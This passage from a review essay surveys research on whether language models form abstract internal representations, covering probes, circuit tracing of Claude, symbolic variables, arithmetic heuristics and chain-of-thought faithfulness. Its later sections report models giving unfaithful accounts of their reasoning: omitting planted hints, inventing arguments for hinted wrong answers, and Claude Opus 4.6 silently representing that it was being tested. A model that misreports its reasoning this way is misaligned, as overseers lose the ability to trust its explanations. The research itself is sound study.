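Force is only one quantity, so Vafa and colleagues also devised a general measure, which they call an inductive bias probe. Unlike the probes described so far, it doesn't read activations. An inductive bias is a tendency to generalise from a few examples in one way rather than another. For example, if two lists of moves lead to the same Othello board, someone who thinks of the game in terms of boards will expect any question about the position to have the same answer for both.

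For Othello, the test assigns 0 or 1 at random to every board and fine-tunes the network on 100 labelled examples. It then looks at the network's guesses $g$ for pairs of new move lists $x$ and $x'$. After many repetitions with different random labels, it estimates

$$R = P\big(g(x) = g(x') \mid \text{same board}\big), \qquad D = P\big(g(x) \neq g(x') \mid \text{different boards}\big).$$

The scores are then rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Both scores are needed because a network that always guessed 1 would have a perfect $R$ without distinguishing any boards. For orbits, the labels are numbers that depend on the planets' masses, positions and velocities. The test checks whether the network gives similar answers for similar physical states, and it often failed to do so.

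A transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.70 for $R$ and 0.62 for $D$. One with no prior training, which learned only from the 100 examples, scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training on the game made the network less likely to distinguish between boards. The Othello-trained network was particularly likely to confuse different boards that allow the same next moves. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) traces this to the training signal, which directly rewards only board features that affect the next legal move. The network learns the remaining squares less directly, partly because they will matter for later moves.

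Even so, such networks can carry some of the board over to a new task. In the same study, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned transformers to predict which colour had more discs. The one already trained on Othello was right 95.6 per cent of the time, against 75.4 per cent for one that started from scratch. The task requires much more information about the board than which moves are legal, so a good deal of the board must have carried over.

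### Kepler, Newton and the test itself

Two replies in February 2026 disputed the result on orbits. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the fine-tuning destroyed what it was supposed to measure. They repeated the experiment and also applied a linear probe to the activations of the trained network without fine-tuning it. On 50 new sets of solar systems, the probe's predictions correlated with the true forces at 0.91, while the fully fine-tuned network's own predictions correlated at only 0.05. The fine-tuning data contained stars of just one mass, and the network lost some of its information about speed and distance as it adapted to them.

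Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the design of the original network, in which Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token. Before training, nothing in such a network indicates that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Even after 20 billion tokens, the network had only partly learned which bins were close together, and it represented a circular orbit internally as a fuzzy cloud. Without accurate distances, it could hardly compute a force that depends on distance.

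Liu and colleagues therefore used the coordinates themselves as numbers, and added noise in training so that the network learned to correct small errors. With 100 past positions to look at, it still didn't become Newtonian. It encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done. When they let it see only the last two positions, it encoded the force almost perfectly instead. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, a planet's position $\vec r$ follows

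$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + (\Delta t)^2\,\vec a_t.$$

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line. Only the acceleration $\vec a_t$ is missing, and it comes from gravity, so a network given just two positions has to compute it. A network given a long history can avoid computing the acceleration by fitting the ellipse, and its long-range predictions were more accurate.

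These findings also weaken Internò's reply. The ellipse-fitting network wasn't built around forces, yet a linear probe still accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in force. A correlation of 0.91 therefore doesn't prove that a network has a Newtonian model, because an accurate description of an orbit contains most of the information needed to estimate the force. Internò and colleagues didn't change the encoded force to see whether the predicted orbit changed with it. Their evidence shows that fine-tuning is an unreliable way to find out what a network contains, but it doesn't settle whether the network they studied used a law of gravity.

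### From small networks to LLMs

There is much less evidence about large models. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven existing language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board, with similar internal features. The finding is therefore not limited to one small network, Othello-GPT. But these models learned the board from Othello games, so the result doesn't show that an LLM forms an equally consistent picture of something it has only read about in ordinary text.

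In their 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues also gave LLMs seating puzzles with three people, three seats and clues such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1". GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. The researchers then gave it two different sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible, and asked which further statements could be true. GPT-4 often gave different answers for the two sets, and scored only 0.21 where a consistent solver would score 1. This fits Goertzel's idea of a patchwork. Three people can sit in three seats in only six ways, so the size of the domain can't explain the inconsistency. But GPT-4 is an old model, and the researchers examined only its answers in these tests.

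The orbit study also tested three newer models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet, with the true force values for ten of them, and had to predict the other forces. The models were told that the planet was orbiting the sun but not that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. All three models could surely have recited Newton's law of gravitation, so they seem not to have recognised that it applied. But the test covered only five solar systems, and models make mistakes on long tasks such as writing out 450 numbers.

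Positive findings about LLMs need the same care. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, cited by Liu and colleagues, found that a map of the world could be read from a language model's internal representations of places. Michael Lepori and colleagues, cited by Beckmann and colleagues, found that language models learned representations from their prompts but sometimes failed to use them when needed.

The small networks support Goertzel's emphasis on how thoroughly the training data cover a domain, but they also show that patchworks can form in toy domains. Networks learned a good map of the same streets when the training routes wandered everywhere, and a poor one when the routes kept to sensible paths. Human writing is more like the sensible paths, since people write what serves their purposes and leave out much of what everyone takes for granted. LLMs therefore quite likely have patchworks where training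 text is sparse, though nobody has measured this in a large model as thoroughly as in the taxi networks.

A network with a poor map gave excellent directions, which supports Goertzel's evidential claim. The results for orbits and shortest routes support his factual claim, but those for Othello and random walks count against it, so it can't be true of transformers in general. The recall account fails in all three domains. The internal board and map favour the abstraction account, even though narrow rules seem to compute the board. The five laws of gravity are a very clear example of the local-rules account. Different data, more layers or a shorter history produced better world models without any new component, which somewhat weakens the architectural claim. For gravity, though, the researchers already knew which law they wanted the network to find.

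## Intermediate steps and variables found inside language models

The networks that learned Othello and the streets of Manhattan each had one narrow task, but Goertzel's argument is about chatbots. He thinks they can turn knowledge into text without an abstract representation in their "RAM state". The most direct way to check this is to trace a chatbot's activations between the question and the answer.

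*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completes with "Austin". The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, as a person might. Or it might have learned a direct link between "Dallas" and "Austin" in training, because the two names often occur together.

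### A simplified copy of the network

Individual neurons, the units that transform the numbers at each position, are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), a companion paper, describes a way to avoid this problem by training a *replacement model*, which imitates the neurons with a large set of *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. The replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. Researchers label a feature by reading passages in which it is active. One feature, for example, is active in passages about law and government in Texas.

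For a given prompt, they calculate how much each active feature raises or lowers the activity of later features and the scores of possible next words. They draw the results as an *attribution graph*, a diagram with features as points and influences as arrows, then delete the weakest points and arrows and group related features by hand. The replacement model doesn't match Claude exactly, so they add a correction wherever the activations differ, but nobody can interpret those corrections. They also copy the attention patterns directly from Claude without explaining them.

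A graph is therefore only a hypothesis about how Claude itself works. The researchers test it by strengthening or suppressing a group of features in Claude and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

### From Dallas to Austin

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features. The word "capital" activates features that push the model to name a capital. Together, these features and the "Texas" features raise the score of "Austin".

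When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features in Claude, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals. They then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to identify the features that stood for California. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, Claude answered "Sacramento", the capital of California.

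This clearly passes the third test of an abstract representation, because the answer changed to match the swap. The word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so a model that went straight from one to the other would not need to represent it. However, the graph also contained arrows directly from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used the intermediate step and the memorised link at the same time.

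Texas is also a particular place, while Goertzel's argument is about rules, relations and structures. The model applied the relation "capital of" to Texas and, after the swap, to California, but it may only have looked up two stored facts, one after the other. Using the result of one look-up as the input to the next is a small piece of reasoning. However, training text covers American state capitals so thoroughly that this example doesn't show what the model can do with other subjects.

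### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Another experiment is better evidence about relations. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had put into groups labelled multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages.

They then replaced the features for "antonym" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, and Claude gave a synonym of "small" in each language. When they replaced the features for small size with features for heat, Claude gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. Replacing the features for the language changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. The relation, the word and the language are therefore largely separate parts that the model can combine, which is what the second and fourth tests check for.

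However, the answer changed only once the synonym features were about four times as active as in an ordinary prompt, and the researchers made them six times as active. The interventions show what the later layers can do with those features, but they are weaker evidence of what the layers normally do.

Lindsey and colleagues also compared the features active on paragraphs with those active on their translations. The overlap was greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different alphabets. If that trend continues, larger models should share more of their representations across languages, contrary to what one would expect from the architectural claim.

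A medical example bears on the argument by Floridi and colleagues that LLMs only appear to weigh explanations. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom to check for. Claude suggested disturbed vision. The prompt didn't name a disease, but it activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and for disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, Claude's most likely suggestion became reduced appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder trouble. Claude had evidently represented two explanations, and its answer depended on the stronger one. But this was a textbook case, and in another case, about a man whose symptoms suggested heart failure, the researchers couldn't tell from the graph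 whether Claude had compared how well each diagnosis fitted.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two paths at once, instead of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, as people learn to do at school. One path makes a rough estimate, with features for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 and then for a sum near 92. The other path works out only the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for a sum that ends in 5. The two paths combine to give 95.

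This works because numbers with the same last digit are 10 apart. If $e$ is the estimate and $s$ is the true sum, then $s$ is the closest number to $e$ with the right last digit whenever

$$|e - s| < 5.$$

The estimate here is off by 3, so the answer is right, and the model never has to carry anything.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the school method, including the carried 1. They traced the features behind the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same two paths. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add separately. This fits Goertzel's evidential claim almost exactly, because the model can correctly describe a procedure without having used it.

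Each addition feature is as narrow as a single entry in an addition table, but the model uses these features wherever it needs to add such numbers, even if the text doesn't mention addition. The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was probably 45. It was active again in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. One volume appeared each year, counting from 1959, so the year was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

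Claude can also use a sum as a step in a longer calculation. Given $(4 + 5) \times 3$, it answered 27. The features for 4 + 5 pushed it towards answering 9, but other features represented that the expression continued, and it then used the 9 in the multiplication.

### Finding a pattern in nonsense

Texas and two-digit sums are familiar from training text. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used patterns of random tokens instead, so that facts about particular words would be no help. One prompt had two complete lines and one to finish:

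    iac ^ ilege ^ iac
    ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
    ks ^ ixe ^

The answer is "ks", because each line has the form ABA. Other prompts used the pattern ABB, which would make the answer here "ixe". Llama-3.1 70B, an open-weight model, got 95 per cent of such prompts right. Gary Marcus and colleagues tested seven-month-old babies on patterns like these in 1999, and researchers have cited that work as evidence that people process symbols.

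Yang and colleagues found three stages in the model, each carried out by a different set of attention heads. A head compares a list of numbers at one position, the *query*, with lists at other positions, the *keys*. Where they match, it copies over a third list, the *value*.

1. *Tokens become variables.* In the early layers, the query at the second "iac" matches the key at the first. The value that comes back mainly represents a position in the line ("first") and says little about which token was there. The second "iac" now carries the information that it repeats the first item, which amounts to the label A. The second "ptest" gets the same label.
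2. *The model finds a pattern in the variables.* In the middle layers, heads at the end of the prompt look back at the last item of each complete line. Both carry the label A, so these heads predict that the next item will be an A too.
3. *The variable becomes a token.* In the later layers, other heads use the label A to find the token that has this role in the unfinished line, which is "ks", and copy it to the output.

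The researchers tested the first two stages with prompts in which the same token had different roles. "iac ilege iac" and "ilege iac iac" both end in "iac", but it is an A in the first pattern and a B in the second. They copied activations from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. This should have made no difference if the heads represented only the token, but it shifted the model's preference from "ks" towards "ixe". The effect occurred mainly at the end of each complete line in the early layers and at the end of the prompt in the middle layers, as the three-stage account predicts.

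Switching heads off supported the same conclusion. The probability of the right answer soon fell to zero when the researchers removed the heads with the largest effects. When they instead started with the heads with the smallest effects in the same layers, they had to remove almost all of the model's roughly 5,000 heads to get the same drop.

They also trained a classifier to tell ABA from ABB using the outputs of the heads in the first two stages. It was more than 98 per cent accurate on tokens that were not in its training data. But the outputs still contained some information about the particular tokens, so the variables are only partly separate from their content. That may be one reason for the sensitivity to irrelevant details that Studdiford and Lupyan found in LLMs.

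### How widespread the variables are

Yang and colleagues tested 13 models from four families, ranging from 124 million to 72 billion weights. All the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models did very well on the patterns and contained all three kinds of head. The older GPT-2 models did poorly and showed no robust sign of the first kind of head. This match between mechanism and performance makes it less likely that the researchers found the heads only because they were looking for them.

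In a well-known simpler mechanism, attention heads find an earlier copy of the current token and repeat whatever came after it. The second-stage heads were almost entirely different from these, with a correlation of only 0.11 between the scores for the two roles. This kind of copying therefore doesn't explain the result.

The same three stages appeared in puzzles about alphabetical order and in analogies based on synonyms and antonyms. The models used many of the same heads for the letter puzzles as for ABA patterns, but heads' scores in the word analogies correlated weakly or negatively with their scores in the other tasks. The models seem to have learned the same method more than once, which is less efficient than having one general mechanism for handling variables.

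Marcus has long argued that networks cannot reason abstractly as people do without built-in machinery for processing symbols. Yang and colleagues accept that symbols may be necessary but conclude that a network can learn to process them. Their results are evidence against the need for built-in machinery, at least for short patterns.

### When training produces a shortcut instead

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, asked what makes a network learn variables. They trained small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns. To see whether a network used variables, they averaged its activations $h$ at the third token over many prompts of each type, then changed the role of that token in a new prompt:

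$$h' = h - \bar h_{ABA} + \bar h_{ABB}.$$

The *flip rate*, the share of answers that switched to the other pattern, was close to zero with 200 training examples and reached 100 per cent with 100,000.

In another experiment, half the tokens appeared only as A during training and the other half only as B. A network trained this way could tell ABA from ABB by checking which half the third token came from, without comparing it with the other tokens. It scored almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind, but its flip rate was near zero, compared with 98 per cent for a network whose tokens could take either role. When Li and Webb reversed the roles of the two halves, networks with a vocabulary of only 100 tokens gave wrong answers, but networks with larger vocabularies handled the reversal.

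Variety in the rules had a similar effect. With 100 tokens, the flip rate when the network first reached high accuracy was 5 per cent for two rules and 95 per cent for ten. Some networks began with a statistical shortcut and switched to variables only after much longer training, although their accuracy was already nearly perfect.

The taxi networks followed the same pattern, forming a good map when trained on varied routes and a poor one when trained on shortest routes. Both results explain how one model could have abstract representations for some subjects and shortcuts for others, depending on how varied its training text was. They also suggest that more varied training text could reduce the shortcuts without adding a new component to the model. Li and Webb found that even a plain network without attention reached a flip rate of 100 per cent, so this ability didn't depend on the transformer's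 design. However, their networks reproduced only part of what Yang and colleagues found, inferring the rule in a similar way but applying it by a different method.

### Subtraction by many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found much less abstraction when they studied arithmetic in four models with downloadable weights. They gave the models short arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =" and used the ones they answered correctly to find the parts of each network that do arithmetic. The models answered without a chain of thought, and each number was a single token, so they couldn't easily work digit by digit.

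In Llama3-8B, a probe could read the answer from the activations only in the second half of the layers, so the researchers examined the neurons there. About 200 neurons in each layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to account for most of the model's performance on a given operation.

Most of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. One is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Others respond when, for example, the first number is even. It takes several of these neurons together to give the answer. If another rule favours numbers that end in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 remain of the 31 whole numbers from 150 to 180. A third rule for a narrower range would then leave 158, the correct answer.

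An automatic procedure matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one such pattern. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on sums that fitted it fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points, while accuracy on other sums fell less. The neurons for other patterns evidently made up for some of the loss.

Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and it is the clearest example of the local-rules account in an LLM. The models' mistakes also fit that account. Sums that Llama3-8B got wrong had, if anything, more matching rules than sums it got right, but those rules gave the correct answer less total support. A single general procedure would be unlikely to fail in that way.

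The rules also appeared early in the training of one model, Pythia-6.9B, and remained its main way of doing arithmetic throughout training. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that improving LLMs' mathematical ability may require fundamental changes to training and architecture. They note that models that split numbers into single digits might work differently. Their evidence also comes from older models doing arithmetic without written steps. A reasoning model can write out the digits and carries in its chain of thought, and the mathematics results of 2025 and 2026 show how much an LLM can achieve that way.

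### Judging the results by the four tests

Claude and Llama both do arithmetic by combining approximate ranges with facts about digits. They differ in the table because researchers found Claude's 6 + 9 feature at work in several kinds of text, while Nikankin and colleagues studied only bare sums in Llama. Llama's rules might turn out to be just as reusable.

| What researchers found | Can they read it? | Does it survive surface changes? | Does changing it change the answer? | Does it combine in new cases? |
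|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" on the way from Dallas to Austin | Yes | Not tested in other wordings | Yes, to the expected capital | Yes, but only with familiar facts |
| The antonym relation | Yes | Yes, in three languages | Yes, with a strong intervention | Yes, with other words and languages |
| The 6 + 9 feature | Yes | Yes, in sums, tables and citations | Yes, from 1995 to 1998 | Yes, with estimates and dates |
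| The variables A and B | Yes, with over 98% accuracy | Yes, with random tokens | Yes | Yes, with new tokens, but only in short patterns |
| Llama's arithmetic rules | Yes, for 91% of the neurons | Not tested outside bare sums | Yes, accuracy falls on matching sums | They add up, but not always correctly |

The evidence in the last column is the weakest. None of the studies asked a model to combine many relations in an unfamiliar domain, as in Potapov's example of the spaceship and the planet. Many narrow rules can also produce a consistent result, as with the board inside Othello-GPT. The local-rules and abstraction accounts can therefore both be right about different stages of the same calculation.

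### What the methods miss

These studies are better evidence of what LLMs can contain than of how they usually work. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from those successes, and even then the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Every example in their paper could have come from a model that used abstract representations on only one prompt in ten.

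A failure to find an intermediate step is just as hard to interpret. In about half the poems they examined, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude activated features for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit" and "habit", before it began the second line of a couplet. In the other half, they couldn't tell whether Claude hadn't planned the rhyme or the replacement model, the more interpretable approximation of Claude that they studied, had no feature for it.

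The choice of method also affects what researchers can find. Attribution graphs take attention patterns as given, so they could easily miss the variables in Yang's study, which are computed by attention heads. In the French version of the antonym prompt, the method did miss an important link between "antonym" and "large", because the link worked by changing where the model attended.

Finding a readable feature doesn't prove that the model relies on it. Claude has features that respond to unfamiliar names and seem to make it decline to answer, but activating them while it answered a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan was not enough to make it decline. Labels can also mislead, because people decide what counts as a pattern. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge this about their own categories, which they defined after looking at the neurons.

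### Reading larger models

By 2026, researchers were applying newer tools to larger models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study that Anthropic published that July, uses a method called the Jacobian lens. The method measures how a small change in the activations $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ would affect the activations $h_{\text{final}}$ at the last layer, at that position and later ones. It then averages this effect over a thousand prompts:

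$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}.$$

Multiplying the current activations by $J_\ell$ and converting the result into word scores gives a list of words the model is disposed to use, now or later. When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, "halfway" and "done" appeared in this list at suitable moments, though neither word was in the prompt or the answer.

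The researchers also suppressed the representations that the lens picks out. The model could still write fluently and make simple inferences, but it had trouble with more complex reasoning that it didn't write down. This supports Goertzel's evidential claim, since fluent text doesn't require these representations, but the model normally has them and needs them for harder problems, which undermines another part of Goertzel's position.

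The lens works with single tokens, so it can find the word "halfway" more easily than a relation with several parts. Its readings are also mostly unintelligible in the first third of the layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that reveals intermediate results more reliably, though they present the work as preliminary. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes a model that seems to have two routes for using the same fact. An intervention disrupted the route used for explicit reports and flexible reasoning but left automatic language processing intact. A researcher who tested only one route could reach the wrong conclusion about whether the model uses the fact.

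*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes another tool, which translates activations into sentences. One copy of a model learns to describe an activation in words, and another copy learns to reconstruct the activation from that description. A more accurate reconstruction implies that the description contains more information about the activation. In Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model represented that it was being tested but did not write this in its output.

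Goertzel's evidential claim also applies to this tool, because an LLM writes the descriptions, and a plausible description can be wrong. Accurate reconstruction gives some protection against this, but the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main examples by other methods.

Researchers disagree about how far such work can go. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic a year later. He writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses such tools for some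 of its monitoring but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be its main safeguard.

Two publications from the company Goodfire are more optimistic. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers gave up on individual neurons too soon and can now understand most of them, even in models with trillions of weights. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons can be described concisely and that people can predict when they will be active. If they are right, mechanisms will be much easier to study, but this won't settle whether those mechanisms are abstract. The neurons Nikankin studied were also easy to describe, but together they formed a set of narrow rules.

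The question is becoming more pressing because newer models do more of their work without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without reasoning in its chain of thought. The computation that replaces the written steps must happen in the activations. It could be a chain of intermediate results like "Texas" or a larger collection of heuristics, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

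Claude's false account of how it added 36 and 59 strongly supports the evidential claim. The factual claim is harder to defend in its general form, because researchers have found relations, variables and intermediate results in the activations of ordinary LLMs and altered them to change the models' answers. The claim may still be true of mental arithmetic and other skills that nobody has examined. The recall account explains the direct link from Dallas to Austin but not the patterns of random tokens. Those patterns and the shared antonym features favour the abstraction account, while Llama's subtraction favours local rules. The architectural claim loses some support because ordinary training produced variables without any special component for them, though only in tasks far simpler than those Goertzel has in mind.

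## Written chains of thought: do the visible steps produce the answer?

Tracing a model's activations is slow and often fails, but a reasoning model also writes out a chain of thought. If that text accurately described how the model reached its answer, anyone could look for abstract reasoning by reading it. The evidence so far is mixed. Most of the rules that models stated for grid puzzles matched their answers, but Claude gave a false account of how it added 36 and 59.

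### Helping, causing and describing

Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 by writing 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 68, then 340 + 68 = 408. Writing the steps *helps* if the model gets more such products right with them than without them. The steps *cause* the answer if changing them changes it, so that replacing 340 with 350 produces 418. They *describe* how the model got the answer only if it split 24 into 20 and 4, rather than, for example, combining a rough estimate with the last digit. Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it describes how the model got its answer. Steps can cause an answer and still be unfaithful if they leave out something else that affected it, such as a note in the prompt that revealed the answer.

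Few researchers doubt that models answer better when they write out their reasoning first. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Ryan Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 907 mostly easy competition problems. It solved 45 per cent when it had to answer immediately and 90.6 per cent when it could reason in writing first.

### Why extra tokens help

In a network with $L$ layers, the activations at position $t$ in layer $\ell$ depend only on the layer below, at that position and earlier ones:

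$$h_t^{(\ell)} = F_\ell\big(h_1^{(\ell-1)}, \dots, h_t^{(\ell-1)}\big).$$

In a single pass through a network with $L$ layers, every step of the calculation moves up a layer, so no chain of dependent steps can be longer than $L$, however long the prompt is. Each written token becomes input for another pass, so writing $T$ tokens extends the longest possible chain to $(T+1)L$ steps. A network with 80 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore run a chain of up to about 80,000 steps instead of 80.

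A model could record an intermediate result with a token whose ordinary meaning is unrelated to it, such as "aha" or a Portuguese word, as long as its choice of token depends on the result. Each token carries very little information, since a choice among 50,000 tokens conveys at most $\log_2 50{,}000 \approx 15.6$ bits.

Because a row of dots is the same whatever the model has computed, it carries nothing back to the bottom layer and can't lengthen the chain. It does add positions where the network can do more calculations in parallel, which can help. Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 paper from New York University in which strings of dots worked in place of a readable chain of thought. In Greenblatt's test, Opus 4.5's score rose from 45 to 51 per cent when it was given the numbers from 1 to 300 before answering, and placeholder Latin worked equally well. But filler provided only about an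 eighth of the improvement that came from written reasoning, and the rest required tokens that the model generated itself.

### Hints that models used but did not mention

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tests whether models mention what influenced their answers. The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint. Some hints were claims that a Stanford professor favoured an answer, and others were answers placed in fake metadata. When a hint had evidently influenced the answer, Claude's chain of thought mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and R1's did so 39 per cent of the time.

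The chains of thought that omitted the hints were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned them, so the models weren't leaving the hints out to save space. In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded Claude for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. It learned to do so more than 99 per cent of the time, but in most of the set-ups it mentioned the hint in under 2 per cent of cases. It often invented an argument for the wrong answer instead. In Anthropic's example, the question asks what increases the risk of cancer, the hint points to fish, and the model argues at length that fish increases the risk.

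A reader of such a text would not learn why the model chose fish. The argument may still have played a part, since a hint could prompt a model to look for reasons that then influence its answer. The test shows that the account is incomplete, but it does not rule out that some of the steps affected the answer.

The percentages are much less certain than the basic finding. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions. The share of influenced answers whose chain of thought mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. For R1 the share was 74.8 per cent, nearly twice as high as in Anthropic's test. Part of the gap may come from how researchers decide what counts as a mention. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall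 rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

By a keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought in Young's study acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that a final answer, like one a person would write, usually summarises the case for a conclusion and leaves out how the writer reached it.

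Training also affects how often models mention such cues. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that reasoning models mention them significantly more often than ordinary models, even after allowing for false positives. Anthropic tried to raise the rate by training Claude on harder mathematics and programming problems. Relative to the starting level, the rate rose by 63 per cent on one set of questions, where it levelled off at 28 per cent, and by 41 per cent on another, where it levelled off at 20 per cent.

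### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) looked for unfaithful reasoning on plain yes-or-no questions. It used 4,834 pairs of questions that differed only in the order of the two things compared, so the correct answer was yes to one question in each pair and no to the other.

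One pair of questions asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. For the first question, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned correctly that a place in the northern hemisphere can't be south of one in the southern hemisphere, and answered no. For the second, it wrote that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents, and again answered no. Each explanation is plausible if read without the other. In 200 attempts at each question, the model answered no 99 per cent of the time to the first and 63 per cent to the second.

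Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model did much better on one question than the other and its errors fitted a general bias towards yes or no on questions of that type. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49 per cent of pairs. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 0.37 per cent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, with a short thinking budget, was 0.04 per cent, or two pairs. Newer reasoning models give contradictory answers far less often. But the test detects only contradictions, so a model that answers both questions correctly for reasons missing from its chain of thought will pass. The low rates for DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore don't conflict with Anthropic's results for those models.

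The contradictions could also arise because reversing a question leads a model to recall different facts, in which case each text could be a fair account of how the model reached that answer. But probes could partly detect the lean towards yes or no in the activations before the model began writing its reasoning, and some models cited different release dates for the same film depending on the order of the question. Arcuschin and colleagues still call their evidence preliminary, since they haven't traced how the lean produces the answer.

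### Steps that hardly affect the answer

Altering the steps is a more direct test of whether they matter. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut chains of thought short after each sentence and asked the model for its answer. If a model gives the same answer from half the chain as from the full chain, the rest of the text probably came after the decision. They note that such text can still be accurate, just as a person can correctly explain a decision after making it.

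Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, a study from Northeastern University and Berkeley, measured the effect of individual steps. They slightly changed the numbers in a step $s$ to make an altered step $s'$, then asked the model to answer straight away. Let $p$ be its confidence in the answer that it gives after the full chain of thought. The score of the step is

$$\tfrac12\Big(\big|p_{\text{intact}}(s)-p_{\text{intact}}(s')\big| + \big|p_{\text{altered}}(s)-p_{\text{altered}}(s')\big|\Big),$$

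where "intact" and "altered" describe the steps before it. The second term is there because of repetition. If a model has already written 340 twice, changing a third mention may have no effect. Altering the earlier steps as well shows whether the third mention could lead to the answer without their support.

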